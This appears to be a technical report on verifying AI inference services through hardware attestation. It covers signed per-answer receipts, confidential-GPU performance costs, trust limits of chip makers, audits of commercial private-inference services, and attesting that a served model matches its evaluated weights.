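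Attestation can help catch the provider in the earlier example, which sells an 8-bit model but secretly serves 5% of requests from a 4-bit copy. If the server records a hash of every set of weights it loads, the 4-bit copy adds a second hash to the evidence. If the copy runs on another machine, that machine can't decrypt requests meant for the attested one, so the measured program would have to forward them. A reader of the source code could find the instruction that does so. This works only if the encryption ends inside the attested machine. Many services decrypt traffic at a load balancer in front of their servers, which lets the provider route requests to any machine, whatever the attestation shows.

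For a closed model, someone still has to link the hash to the name under which the model is sold or, as attested evaluations try to do, to a set of test results.

### Linking each answer to the evidence

NVIDIA calls attestation "typically a one-time startup event". That is enough for a model owner deciding whether to hand over a decryption key. A customer checking a later answer needs more evidence, because the server may have since loaded other weights or an adapter (a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour), or someone may have exploited a flaw in the server. The answer may also have come from elsewhere.

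The encrypted connection in *OpenPcc* solves part of this problem for the user, but not for anyone else. The user and the machine hold the same key, so the user could fabricate a conversation and encrypt it just as the machine would have, and an auditor who saw the record later could not tell. Connections of this kind also need request numbers, or the host could deliver an old encrypted answer in reply to a new question.

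A signed receipt for each answer fixes both problems. The virtual machine generates a signing key, keeps the private half, and includes the public half in its attestation. For every answer, the server then signs a hash of what went in and what came out. The inference receipt in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* has the form

σ = Sign(H(system prompt, σ_in, σ_M, output), nonce),

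where σ_in and σ_M are earlier signed statements that fix the input and the weights. Anyone with the answer, the relevant hashes and the chip makers' certificates can check such a receipt later. The formula leaves out the sampling settings, so the measured program would have to fix them or add them to the hash.

Receipts take little time to produce. A processor takes several milliseconds to generate a fresh hardware report, and in tests with two to six users, *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* measured 6 to 11 milliseconds per user using fresh reports. Signing with a key that the hardware had attested only once took about half a millisecond. A server can also collect many answers in a Merkle tree and sign only the top hash. Each user then receives the few hashes needed to connect their answer to the signed hash, without learning anything about other people's answers.

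Guan's AEX proposal, which signs requests and replies at the API level, could carry these receipts. It attaches the signature to an ordinary response, supports streamed replies, and lets each intermediary sign for the changes it makes to a request or an output. If the signing key were kept inside an attested machine, the provider could no longer sign an answer that the measured program did not produce.

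Attestation, combined with a hash of the weights and a receipt, comes close to execution integrity. The verifier can conclude that a known program, running on protected hardware with known weights, reported this output for this input, but attestation doesn't check the arithmetic. If a bug makes the program skip a layer, it will still sign the faulty answer, whereas a full proof of the stated computation would fail.

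### What confidential mode costs

*OpenPcc* compares its prototype with the same service on the same machine with confidential mode and the added encryption switched off. The tests used prompts of 32 to 1,024 tokens, batches of 1 to 64 requests and replies of 128 tokens. The protections delayed the first token by a median of 6.7% and slowed the rest of the reply by a median of 3.8%. The largest delay was 28.9%, for a single 32-token prompt, which gives the GPU so little work that small fixed delays make up a larger share of the total time.

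Producing the joint attestation took about two seconds, far longer than any other step. *PAL\*M* (2026), which attests models and datasets on similar hardware, reports about one second. The prototype generates a joint attestation only once per attestation token. One user sending requests back to back could make about 200 in five minutes, so attestation and the user's own checks would add an average of about 11 milliseconds per request.

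These percentages make the overhead look slightly smaller than it is because the baseline is slow. At a batch of 64 with 1,024-token prompts, the unprotected model generates 63 tokens a second for each request when the tester runs it directly, but only 26 when requests pass through the gateway and its network protocol. Any fixed delay is a smaller share of the total time when each token already takes longer. The test also used an 8-billion-parameter model on one GPU, which is much smaller than what large providers serve.

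Measurements on Blackwell chips cover larger models. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026), both of Confidential.ai, ran models on a server with eight B200s, changing only whether confidential mode was on. NVIDIA ran its own tests on the newer B300.

| Measured by | Set-up | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, Qwen2.5-72B, patched software | Under 1% at most loads, 6.5% for the worst mix of lengths |
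| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s, MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters) | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, same model | 2.8% to 3.6% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, same model, replies of only 256 tokens | 14.4% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, Qwen3-8B, serving software as shipped | 34% to 39% |
| NVIDIA | B300 server, Qwen3.5-397B, patched software | 1.0% to 7.5% |

NVIDIA advertises up to 98% of normal performance, but only two of the fourteen throughput results in its table reach that level. The average throughput loss was about 5% for prompts of 1,024 tokens and 3% for prompts of 8,192. Both parties found losses in the low single digits for typical workloads on well-tuned systems, so 2% to 5% seems a reasonable range for planning. Neither included the time needed for attestation or for starting the virtual machine.

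Even on a single GPU, confidential mode adds a delay each time the processor submits an operation to the GPU, because each command crosses an encrypted channel. Asad and Grunseid measured 3.5 microseconds per submission in normal mode and 15.7 in confidential mode. In their test of a 9-billion-parameter model, one common serving program made about 185 submissions for each round of tokens. At roughly 12 extra microseconds each, these add 2.2 milliseconds to a round that normally takes 4.5, close to the measured increase of 2.3. Larger batches reduce the relative slowdown, since each round takes longer but needs about the same number of submissions. The provider can also record the whole sequence of operations once and submit it as a unit, which reduced the slowdown from 141% to 4% in a synthetic test.

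The other slowdown on a single GPU comes from copying data, which accounts for the 34% to 39% loss in the table. After each round, the server copies the new tokens back from the GPU. Normally the GPU works on the next round during the copy, but in confidential mode it has to wait. In the Qwen3-8B test, the GPU was busy 57% of the time, down from 74%. A patch that moves the copying to a separate thread removes nearly all of this loss, but the main serving programs did not yet include it as standard when Asad and Grunseid ran their tests.

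Copies from ordinary memory to the GPU ran at 51.6 gigabytes a second without protection and, in different tests, at 3.5 to 10 with it. A provider that keeps the whole model in GPU memory notices the slowdown only while loading the model. Designs that repeatedly move weights or stored context in and out of the GPU would be slowed throughout.

When several GPUs share a model, they also encrypt the data they exchange, which reduces the bandwidth between them by 10% to 18%. Software can't remove this overhead, but its effect depends on how the provider divides the model. GPUs that work on every layer together must combine their results at each layer. In one test with this division, the loss rose from 9% for prompts of 4,000 tokens to 14.5% for prompts of 32,000. With a different model, where each GPU handled attention for its own requests, the loss fell from 11% to 2% over the same range. Longer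 replies also reduce the loss, because most of the exchange happens while the GPUs process the prompt.

None of these tests spread one model over several servers. Asad and Grunseid explain that confidential mode blocks the fast path that GPUs in different servers normally use to exchange data, so the data has to pass through the CPUs. That could slow the largest models, which many providers run across servers. A newer standard for encrypted links between chips should remove the detour once CPUs, GPUs and network cards all support it. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises near-native speed for a whole rack of its Rubin generation, the successor to Blackwell.

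### The limits of trusting the hardware

Every signature in an attestation leads back to a key that a chip maker controls, and whoever holds the root keys could certify a chip that does not exist. Verification also relies on the makers' online services. If NVIDIA's service is down, Intel's does not issue a joint token, and even a local copy of the GPU checker has to get its reference hashes and revocation lists from NVIDIA. Trusting the chip makers instead of the model provider is an improvement for a customer who mainly distrusts the provider, since Intel and NVIDIA gain little from helping it cheat, but a foreign government might reasonably disagree.

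Outsiders can inspect only part of the H100's confidential mode, because NVIDIA publishes neither the firmware nor a full specification. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed how it works by intercepting messages between the driver and the chip. They could not establish which of the GPU's security processors writes the attestation report; an NVIDIA talk attributes the job to one and NVIDIA's patents to another. They reported their security findings to NVIDIA. They also list published flaws in both SEV-SNP and TDX, which AMD and Intel have to fix through firmware updates. An attacker who breaks into the virtual machine also defeats the GPU's protection, because the virtual machine controls the GPU.

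Measured code can still have bugs. A hash identifies a program but does not show that it is safe, and a model server contains an operating system, a GPU driver and a large serving program. Anyone who finds a way to run commands inside the server can change its answers without changing the measurements. *OpenPcc* reduces this risk by removing remote login, command shells and administrator accounts from the virtual machine.

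The verifier also needs to know which source code a hash corresponds to, which requires a build process that gives every independent builder exactly the same file. The prototype does not have one yet and starts from an ordinary Debian Linux image. The checks listed for its client include comparing the hash of the virtual machine's firmware with a reference value, but there is no such comparison for the kernel or the serving program. *OpenPcc*'s security analysis assumes that an altered program would fail verification, which is true only if the client's policy also includes the measurements of the kernel and the serving program.

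Physical access is the most awkward limit, because the party under suspicion often owns the machines. Under NVIDIA's threat model, as Gu and colleagues describe it, the design should withstand an operator who controls the host software, intercepts traffic between processor and GPU, or removes and reattaches the GPU. The model excludes sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip package to reach the connections or memory inside, and does not guarantee availability. *OpenPcc* also excludes denial of service, as well as side channels, which it relies on the chip makers to address.

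Sources disagree on whether confidential mode encrypts the GPU's memory. *OpenPcc* and *C8s* state that it does. *CloakLM* (2026) states that the mode only controls access, and that the weights are stored unencrypted because decrypting them for every pass would be too slow. This is consistent with Gu and colleagues, who write that code and data must be unencrypted in the GPU's memory at runtime. The difference hardly matters against an attacker who has only software. If the memory is unencrypted, protection against an attacker with laboratory equipment would depend on how hard it is to reach memory inside the package without destroying the chip, which Gu and colleagues consider very hard.

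Researchers have published physical-access attacks on both Intel's and AMD's technology. A successful attack can affect more than one server, because anyone who obtained a chip's attestation key could sign reports for software that never ran. There are three partial defenses.

The first is site security. Nertney and Mandakolathur mention restricted entry, vetted technicians and isolated management networks as parts of a trustworthy system. A remote customer cannot see any of these, and an attestation normally shows what code is running but not where. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) proposes tying the virtual machine's report to a second report from a security chip that the cloud company vouches for, so the customer can tell that both come from the same physical machine. A model company that rents its servers would then need the cloud company's help to tamper with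 them, but the method adds little if the model company runs its own data centre.

Intel's token shows whether the processor's firmware is up to date, so a verifier can guard against known flaws by refusing machines that are behind. The client in *OpenPcc* accepts a status of "OutOfDate", presumably for convenience in a prototype, but a verifier who expects cheating should reject it. Updates help only with flaws that the maker can and will fix, which may not include attacks that it considers out of scope.

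Chip makers can also revoke the certificate of a compromised chip. Intel's sample token includes the revocation status of each GPU's certificates, and because the prototype's tokens expire after five minutes, a revoked chip would soon fail attestation. But the maker must first learn of the compromise, and an operator who has extracted a key for private use has a strong incentive to hide it.

How much these limits matter depends on what the provider stands to gain. If the 4-bit copy needs half as much computing as the 8-bit model, serving 5% of requests from it saves 2.5% of the computing, roughly the overhead of confidential mode. Few companies would attack their own hardware for that and risk an employee talking. The same hardware gives inspectors much weaker assurance that a state laboratory isn't hiding a military model, because the laboratory has skilled engineers, full control of the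 building and a strong motive.

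## What attested AI services let outsiders check

Several companies already run AI services on this kind of hardware. How much outsiders can learn depends on who checks the attestation, whether anyone can rebuild the software and match it to its measurement, whether the provider publishes a hash of the weights, and what ties each answer to the evidence. Few services publish this hash. Most providers designed their services to keep prompts or weights secret, which they can do without disclosing which model they run.

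### Services built for secrecy

Apple's Private Cloud Compute and Google's Private AI Compute both run AI features that are too demanding for a phone. Apple records its server software in a public log, and a phone sends its request only to a server whose attested software is in that log. Google's servers check one another's attestations, so users have to trust Google to carry out the checks. Apple's approach gives outsiders much more to examine. But neither company sells its phone users a model by name, so these users mainly need to know that the company can't read their data.

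Meta had the same aim for WhatsApp's Private Inference, which summarizes messages that Meta itself should not be able to read. The security firm Trail of Bits audited it before launch and found several vulnerabilities, which Meta has since patched. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) concludes that any input the hardware does not measure can become a weakness. The audit was about privacy, but this conclusion also applies to model identity, because in many services the hardware does not measure the weights.

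A service can keep prompts secret whichever model it runs, so prompt privacy doesn't show which model answered. The provider that secretly serves 5% of requests from a 4-bit copy could run that copy in a protected machine and still keep every prompt private. Keeping the weights secret helps the customer even less, because the provider is hiding them from customers too.

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, requires that a model's owner be able to confirm that the program receiving the weights is one it has authorized. The paper makes the equivalent check for customers, that their data is going to the real inference program, optional. Without that check, the data may still be confidential, but customers have to take the model owner's word for it.

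Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) outlines how the company might build such a system. A small trusted program, the loader, decrypts weights and prompts and passes them to the AI chip. The loader runs only code signed by Anthropic's build server, which is supposed to ensure that several engineers have reviewed it. A key server checks the loader's attestation before releasing the decryption keys. Anthropic was also exploring ways for other parties to validate the code and run their own key servers. It described this as early research and said it was too soon to predict what features might follow.

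Even if customers could see the loader's attestation, it would not identify the model. Anthropic describes the loader as "agnostic to model architecture details", so the same measured program could run a large model or a small one. Customers would also need evidence about the separate API server that decrypts each request and handles most of the logic, because that server could choose where to send the request.

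*On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, from the AI risk research institute MIRI, suggests that the choice between privacy and verification may be a false one, since the same hardware can keep a computation private and let outsiders verify its code. A provider that already runs an attested service could also let outsiders check which model it runs by making the attestation cover the weights.

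### Matching a measurement to source code

Compiling the same source code twice often produces two different files, because the compiler may record the time, process files in another order or use a newer version of a library. A reproducible build holds these constant, so outsiders can compile the published source and compare the result's hash with the measurement.

Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, takes this approach in the encrypted version of Model Vault, its hosted service. According to Cohere's *Remote Attestation*, the system image, the serving workload and the policy for what may run are open source and reproducibly built. A customer, or someone the customer hires, can therefore rebuild them and compare the result with the measurements Cohere approved.

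Another method is to compile the software inside a protected environment, so that the hardware can attest to the build. *Verifying TEE Applications*, a walkthrough of the open-source framework dstack, describes this method and warns that it guarantees only the integrity of the build, not the quality of the code.

Someone still has to read the code. Andrew Miller's *Auditing a project*, a guide to auditing attested software, starts once the auditor knows that the running program matches a particular version of the source. The auditor finds out what the project claims and turns those claims into testable statements, for instance that the prompt on a receipt is the prompt the model received. The auditor then runs a local copy and tries to make each statement fail by sending malformed requests, editing stored files or restarting the program mid-task. The findings apply only to the version examined,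 so every update needs another review.

Even with reproducible builds, a provider could make a special build with weaker protections for one customer and tell that customer to expect its hash. Transparency logs make this hard to hide. A transparency log is a public list whose operator can add entries but cannot change or remove them unnoticed. If the customer's software accepts only measurements in the log, the provider has to publish the special build where everyone can see it.

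These logs usually store their entries in a Merkle tree, so a proof that a measurement is in the log needs only one hash for each level of the tree. For a log with a million entries, that is about 20 hashes of 32 bytes, or 640 bytes. A similar proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order. The log deters cheating only if somebody reads it. A dishonest operator could also show different logs to different people, so independent monitors compare the top hashes they receive.

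The protection customers get also depends on how their software handles updates. Cohere signs each new list of approved measurements and records the signature in Rekor, a public log. The Cohere proxy, which runs on the customer's side, downloads the lists and installs any release with a valid signature. This protects customers from a cloud company or hacker who swaps the software. If Cohere itself approved a bad version, the proxy would accept it, although the public record would let someone discover this later. To avoid that risk, a customer would have to hold back each release until someone had reviewed it.

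### Publishing a hash of the weights

Tinfoil, a company that serves open-weight models, includes the weights in its attestation. Tinfoil (2026) explains the method, called Modelwrap, in *How Tinfoil Proves Exactly What Model Is Running*. The company downloads a specific version of a model from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, packs it into a read-only disk image, and divides the image into blocks of 4,096 bytes. It builds a Merkle tree over the blocks and puts the top hash into the operating system kernel's startup settings. The processor measures those settings, so its attestation covers the hash before the machine reads any weights.

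The kernel then checks every block as the serving program reads it. If a block does not match the tree, the read fails, so an operator cannot feed the program altered data by changing the disk after startup. The serving program needs no changes, so Tinfoil can use the standard version of vLLM, a popular program for serving models.

Tinfoil measured the tree's storage overhead at about 0.8%. Most of this comes from the 32-byte hash for each 4,096-byte block, which adds 0.78%, and the smaller upper levels add the rest. Packaging a 554-gigabyte version of the model Kimi K2 took 13 minutes and 25 seconds, and only has to be done once. In the worst case, the checks make loading a model from a fast disk take about 80% longer. They cause no further slowdown once the weights are in the GPU's memory.

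Anyone can download the same public weights, run Modelwrap and compare the top hash with the one in the attestation. A match identifies the files, but a serving program could still quantize the weights after loading them without changing the hash, so the customer also needs to know the program's settings. Tinfoil keeps its configuration in a public code repository, where an automated process creates each release and records its measurements in a transparency log. According to Tinfoil's *Attestation Architecture*, the machine compares its configuration file with an attested hash at startup.

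According to *Simple Attestation Architecture*, Tinfoil also attests the server that routes requests, so it couldn't serve some requests from a 4-bit copy of the model without visibly changing the public code or configuration. Tinfoil says it hasn't seen another provider offer this guarantee. It has an obvious interest in saying so, but none of the other services described here offers anything close to it for model weights.

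Cohere's documentation shows how a service can attest to its software in detail without establishing which model it runs. It lists measurements of the firmware, kernel, serving workload, container policy and GPU driver, but does not mention a hash of the weights. If the weights are part of the measured image, a customer could confirm that by rebuilding the image; otherwise, the attestation does not identify the weights.

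### Who checks, and what ties an answer to the check

How Cohere's customers verify the evidence depends on the machine's processor. On AMD machines, the proxy sends a fresh nonce and checks the raw evidence it gets back, relying on NVIDIA's online service for the GPU. On Intel machines, Intel's attestation service checks the evidence and issues a token that stays valid for a few minutes. The AMD route gives the customer more control. In both cases the proxy is Cohere's software, so a customer who doesn't trust Cohere would need to examine the proxy too.

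Some services that used to check their own machines now leave this to the chip maker. NEAR AI, which also serves models from protected hardware, now uses Intel's attestation service, so the operator no longer decides whether its own machines pass. Intel can also supply evidence that the programs that issued an attestation token were unmodified and running in Intel's own protected hardware. This guards against a hacked or dishonest operator of the attestation service, but it doesn't help a customer who distrusts Intel as a chip maker.

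The chain of checks gets longer when a service passes requests between several machines. In *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*, Bednar (2026) examined Venice, a service that resells access to models, after writing an encryption proxy for it. A prompt goes first to a gateway run by the company Phala, then to a router, and finally to the machine with the GPU. Each has to check the next, and Bednar could verify the chain only through the second hop. The measurements did not cover the serving software or the weights. The gateway also compiled its code at startup, using files left over from earlier runs, so an auditor had no fixed program to match with the source.

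Most of these services rely on the encrypted connection to link an individual answer to the attestation evidence, which convinces only the customer. Cohere also attaches an attestation certificate to every response, covering the policy, processor, GPU and software. Cohere does not say that the certificate includes a hash of the request or the answer, which an auditor would need to check the exchange later. Phala's *Private Inference* advertises a signed receipt, an attestation report from its gateway, and a reference to the attested session with the server behind it. Phala offers these in one format for its own models and those of other providers, including Tinfoil and NEAR AI.

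| Service | Who checks the attestation | Can outsiders match the software to its source? | Is a hash of the weights exposed? | What ties an answer to the evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's design of June 2025 | A key server; outside validators under consideration | Anthropic's engineers review and sign the code | Not in the published outline | Nothing yet offered to customers |
| Cohere's encrypted Model Vault | The customer's proxy on AMD, Intel's service on Intel | Yes, by rebuilding it | Not among the listed measurements | An encrypted connection and a certificate with each response |
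| Tinfoil | The customer's software | Source and measurements are public | Yes | A connection to an attested server |
| Venice, as tested by Bednar | The customer's software for the first part of the chain | No, because the gateway compiles its code at startup | No | Encryption to the gateway's attested key |

### Miller's audit of private-inference services

Miller also runs a public audit of services that claim to process prompts privately. His *Is private inference real yet?* gives verdicts on five offerings as of early May 2026. The audit is partly automated and partly manual.

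A program requests attestation evidence from each service every day. It checks whether the evidence includes the program's fresh nonce, whether the processor's report is valid, whether that report covers the encryption key, and whether the GPU is attested. It also looks for a hash of the file listing the programs the machine runs, and for attestation of the machine behind any gateway. In the May results, one of 22 entries passed overall, partly because several requests failed or timed out.

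The manual part covers what a program cannot easily test, such as whether the operator has hidden ways to get in, whether customers can reproduce the code measurements, and how openly the operator changes its software. A service reaches Stage 1 if it meets these requirements and stays at Stage 0 if it fails one or reveals too little for anyone to judge.

RedPill's Phala-hosted models failed because the operator could log in remotely. They ran on a development version of the operating system that accepts remote logins, and a startup script gave the operator's key full administrator access. The hardware measured this script correctly and an attestation check would pass, but the operator could still read prompts or replace the model. Miller notes that no check by the customer can fix this, but switching to the production version of the same system would. Three months later, Bednar found that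 Venice's Phala-run gateway was also using a development image.

Models that RedPill obtained from a provider called Chutes failed verification because the evidence did not include GPU attestation or the hash of the program list. Chutes' *Private AI Inference Verifiable Confidential LLM Serving* advertises Intel and NVIDIA protections, measured boot, remote attestation and a rule that only signed software may run. These claims may all be true, but customers can't verify the protections if the service doesn't provide the evidence for them.

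Venice got a mixed result because it depends on other companies' machines, which vary in quality. The connection instructions it publishes for AI agents also named the wrong encryption protocol, linked to a nonexistent page and left out the standard verification steps. An agent that followed them would accept the first key it received, so the attestation would provide no protection.

Two services, Tinfoil and NEAR AI, reached Stage 1. Miller found that none of the settings Tinfoil's operator can change affect the path a prompt takes. NEAR AI qualified only for customers whose software is as strict as the client in the audit, which accepts only the exact measurements on an approved list. NEAR AI publishes each change to its list of programs on a blockchain, and the client refuses to connect after a change until somebody has reviewed it. NEAR AI's own gateway, however, had no list of approved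 programs, so it would accept any up-to-date Intel machine, whatever software that machine was running.

On 5 May 2026, the client requested DeepSeek-V3.1 and found that the service was offering Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a different company's model, without telling the customer. This may have been innocent, because one of the service's error messages mentions aliases for model names, so an old name could have been redirected to a newer model. The service had attested hardware, but privacy checks alone would not have revealed the change. The client detected it because it also compared the model's name with the one it had requested. A name is much weaker evidence than a hash, and this comparison would not have exposed a 4-bit copy under the same name.

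The audit also has weaknesses. Miller acknowledges that its software read tokens from Intel's and NVIDIA's services without checking their signatures, so a forged token could have passed. None of Tinfoil's six entries passed any automated check, so Tinfoil's Stage 1 verdict rests entirely on the manual review. The stages also measure privacy more than model identity. A service could meet all the requirements described above without publishing a hash of its weights.

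### What the main closed-model services offer

As of August 2026, ordinary customers of the largest closed-model APIs apparently could not obtain an attestation. Bednar wrote that month that services such as Claude and GPT offer only a policy promise about how they handle data. *Verifiable AI Inference* (dcolley, 2026), a survey from May, found that API contracts typically do not tie the model on the bill to the weights that ran. Both sources have a single author and neither systematically reviews the companies' products, so they could have missed a limited offer to particular business customers. Cohere, a commercial model developer, does provide attestation, though without publishing a hash of the weights.

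Google has used attestation with a closed model for evaluators, but not for customers. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an August 2026 test of Gemini in which the evaluators' questions were kept secret from Google and the model's weights from the evaluators. So the obstacle to offering attestation to customers is probably not a lack of suitable technology.

A closed-model provider could publish a hash without publishing the weights. Tinfoil's method already supports this, and customers see the same hash until the model changes. Flashbots, a research organization that works on trusted hardware, suggests recording a model fingerprint as a compromise for proprietary services, so users can check for changes over time and compare what different accounts receive. These checks would catch a provider that quietly downgrades its model at busy hours or gives some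 customers a worse one.

Providers may hesitate to publish hashes because competitors and customers could see from each new hash that the model had changed, and a company that updates its models often may not want to explain every update. Tinfoil (2026) notes in a separate post that developers may consider even the size of their weights highly sensitive. A hash does not reveal the size, but a fuller description of the serving system might.

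## Attesting that the served model is the evaluated model

A customer who has a hash of the weights can check that the provider is still using the same file, but not whether the model in that file is safe, capable or anything like its description. A provider could attest truthfully to a bad model. Customers and regulators rely on evaluations, such as benchmarks and safety tests, for evidence of quality, and these help only if the provider serves the model that the evaluators tested.

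*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) splits any claim about a model into two assertions. The first is that evaluators tested a configuration and found a certain property. The second is that people who later use the same model name reach that configuration. The first can be true even if nobody outside the company can check the second. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o unusually agreeable, then reversed it within four days. The model's name stayed the same throughout, so researchers who had tested it a few days earlier couldn't know whether their results still applied.

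*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. Seven publish quantitative safety results, and all nine offer dated or versioned model names, but none publishes enough for an outsider to match an API response with the evaluation of the model that produced it. DeepSeek, for example, has offered "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 but has replaced the model behind that name several times.

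Choosing a dated version may not ensure that customers get the model that was evaluated. OpenAI's API returns a "system fingerprint", a label for the configuration behind a response. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 observations of this label for six model names over two months. They found that none of the names, even the dated versions, had a label stable enough to rely on. A new label could reflect a harmless server update, so customers can't tell from it whether the weights changed.

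Attestation can close the gap if it covers the evaluation as well as the model. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) suggested doing this in two stages. In the first, a protected machine runs the test and signs

(h(M), h(C), h(D), s),

where h is a hash function, M the weights, C the test code, D the test questions and s the score. In the second, the deployed server attests to the weights it has loaded. If their hash equals h(M), the score belongs to the weights that produce the answers.

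### Testing secret weights with secret questions

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype of this chain. Their design assumes that the provider won't share its weights and that the auditor won't show the provider the test questions. A regulator and the auditor agree on the questions and test code beforehand. Users want to know that they are talking to the model that passed the audit.

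The audit runs in a fresh TEE. The provider checks the TEE's attestation, then encrypts its weights so that only the TEE can read them, and the auditor does the same with its test. The test runs against the model in a sandbox, which prevents the test or the model's code from interfering with the software that takes the measurements. The TEE then publishes a single overall score in a transparency log, along with an attestation covering the hashes of the model and the test.

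This arrangement hides the weights from the auditor and the questions from the provider, so the provider can't train its model on the questions. Google's August 2026 test of Gemini hid the same information from each side. But customers can't read the questions either, so they have to trust that the auditor and regulator chose good ones.

To serve the model, a second TEE downloads the audit's attestation from the log and includes it in its own attestation. It loads the weights and shuts down if their hash doesn't match the audited one. Each answer comes with a fresh attestation covering the hash of the weights, the prompt, the answer and the score. A user who receives a harmful answer can take this record to the regulator to show that an audited model produced it.

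In the published pseudocode for the audit step, the signature covers the hashes of the model and the test but not the score, which the TEE publishes separately. Someone could therefore attach a false score to a genuine attestation. The accompanying text does tie the score to the hashes, so the omission may be a slip. Adding the score to the signed data would fix it.

The prototype runs without a GPU in AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's protected environment for CPUs. It uses a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to save memory. The researchers ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU for knowledge, XSum for summarization and ToxicChat for toxic replies. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on an unprotected CPU and $0.12 on an unprotected GPU. The enclave costs 2.2 times as much as the CPU and about 48 times as much as the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues report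 that the enclave costs 21.7 times as much as GPU inference, but that is the ratio of the unprotected CPU's cost to the GPU's. The enclave processes 1.84 tokens a second, so 100,000 tokens take about 15 hours, compared with eight minutes on the GPU.

Most of this cost comes from the choice of hardware. A GPU in confidential mode usually loses only a few per cent of its throughput, so an audit on one should cost little more than an ordinary test. At least for models that run on one server, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* now seems too pessimistic in predicting that the overhead of enclaves would limit verifiable audits to a few critical systems.

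A score measured on a 4-bit version may not hold for the full model. In the design's optional first step, a TEE quantizes the full model and attests that the smaller file came from it. The provider can then have the smaller model audited and serve the full one, treating the score as an approximation. In the prototype's tests, the 4-bit version scored 51.4% on MMLU and the 16-bit version 58.9%. Some of this 7.5-point gap may come from a difference in context length, but it is too large to ignore.

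A provider that sells an 8-bit model but secretly serves a 4-bit copy could obtain a genuine attestation that the copy was derived from the 8-bit model. A verifier that accepts any model derived from an audited one would therefore accept the 4-bit copy. To prevent this, verifiers should require the hash of the model that produced the answer to match the hash in the audit.

Users of the prototype also have to trust Amazon, which designs the protected hardware and owns the machines. An auditor could repeat the test on several makers' hardware and let each user decide which attestation to believe. But a successful attack on any one of these technologies would then expose both the weights and the questions.

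### From training data to chat session

An audit of finished weights doesn't show how the provider made them. *PAL*M* extends attestation back to the training data using property attestation, in which a machine proves a statement about a model or dataset without revealing either. For example, it can prove that a provider fine-tuned a certain model on a certain dataset. *Laminator* (2024) introduced hardware-based property attestation for machine learning, but for smaller models that run inside Intel's older SGX enclaves. *PAL*M* adapts the method to language models on a TDX virtual machine with an H100.

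Each attestation names an operation and includes hashes of what went in and what came out. The main operations are:

| Operation | Hashed inputs | Hashed outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing | Original dataset | Processed dataset |
| Training | Model architecture, dataset, training settings, tokenizer (which splits text into tokens) | Trained weights |
| Fine-tuning or quantization | Existing weights, tokenizer, settings, type of change, any adapter or extra dataset | New weights |
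| Evaluation | Weights, tokenizer, test questions | Score |
| Chat session | Weights, tokenizer, latest request | Latest answer, history of the session |

The measured program hashes the inputs as it loads them, runs the operation and hashes the outputs. The processor then signs these hashes, the operation's name and a challenge, such as a timestamp, that shows when the request was made. If the operation used the GPU, the evidence includes the GPU's attestation. The verifier can check the evidence later without having taken part in the operation.

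These attestations form a chain when the output of one operation is the input of the next. For the 8-bit model, the chain could be

h(D) → h(M₁₆) → h(M₈) → h(answer).

Here a training attestation links the dataset D to the 16-bit weights M₁₆, a quantization attestation links M₁₆ to the 8-bit weights M₈, and a session attestation links M₈ to the answer. An evaluation attestation links M₈ to its score. The secret 4-bit copy has a different hash, so it can't replace M₈ in this chain.

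A training dataset may be too large for protected memory. The Pile, for example, takes up more than 800 gigabytes. The program has to leave such a dataset on disk and read records as it needs them. *PAL*M* hashes each record as the program reads it, because if the file were hashed in advance, the machine's operator could swap records before the program read them. A single ordinary running hash wouldn't work, because training reads the records in random order and every order would give a different result.

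An incremental multiset hash gives the same result in any order. It converts each record into a number and multiplies the numbers together modulo a prime q:

H = h(d₁ ‖ 1) × h(d₂ ‖ 2) × … × h(dₙ ‖ n) mod q,

where dᵢ is record i and ‖ joins the record to its position in the dataset. Suppose q is 101 and three records give 5, 7 and 11. Their product is 385, which leaves a remainder of 82 whatever order the program reads them in. If the operator alters the third record and its number becomes 20, the product is 700 and the remainder is 94. The real system uses a 2,048-bit prime, which makes it impractical to find altered records that give the right remainder.

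The positions in the formula prevent the operator from reordering the records. Without them, the operator could supply record 2 when the program asked for record 1, and record 1 when it asked for record 2, and the product would stay the same. The order of training can affect the finished model.

The program stores only one running value, however large the dataset is, but it must read every record exactly once. The researchers suggest a Merkle tree for operations that use only part of a dataset, though this needs more work per record. A separate attestation can show that the multiset hash and an ordinary hash belong to the same dataset, so that a verifier can match the dataset with a published file.

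The table compares running times with and without these measurements. Both times come from a machine already running TDX, so the comparison excludes the overhead of confidential mode itself.

| Operation | Without measurements | With measurements | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B, data on disk | 266.6 minutes | 269.2 minutes | 1% |
| Quantizing Llama-3.1-8B | 12.9 minutes | 13.5 minutes | 5% |
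| Testing it on MMLU, questions in memory | 18.0 minutes | 18.5 minutes | 3% |
| Testing it on MMLU, questions on disk | 18.0 minutes | 19.6 minutes | 9% |
| Answering one prompt | 14.5 seconds | 43.3 seconds | 198% |
| Answering 50 prompts in a session | 227.0 seconds | 256.2 seconds | 13% |
| Computing statistics on the BookCorpus dataset, data on disk | 331.7 minutes | 577.0 minutes | 74% |

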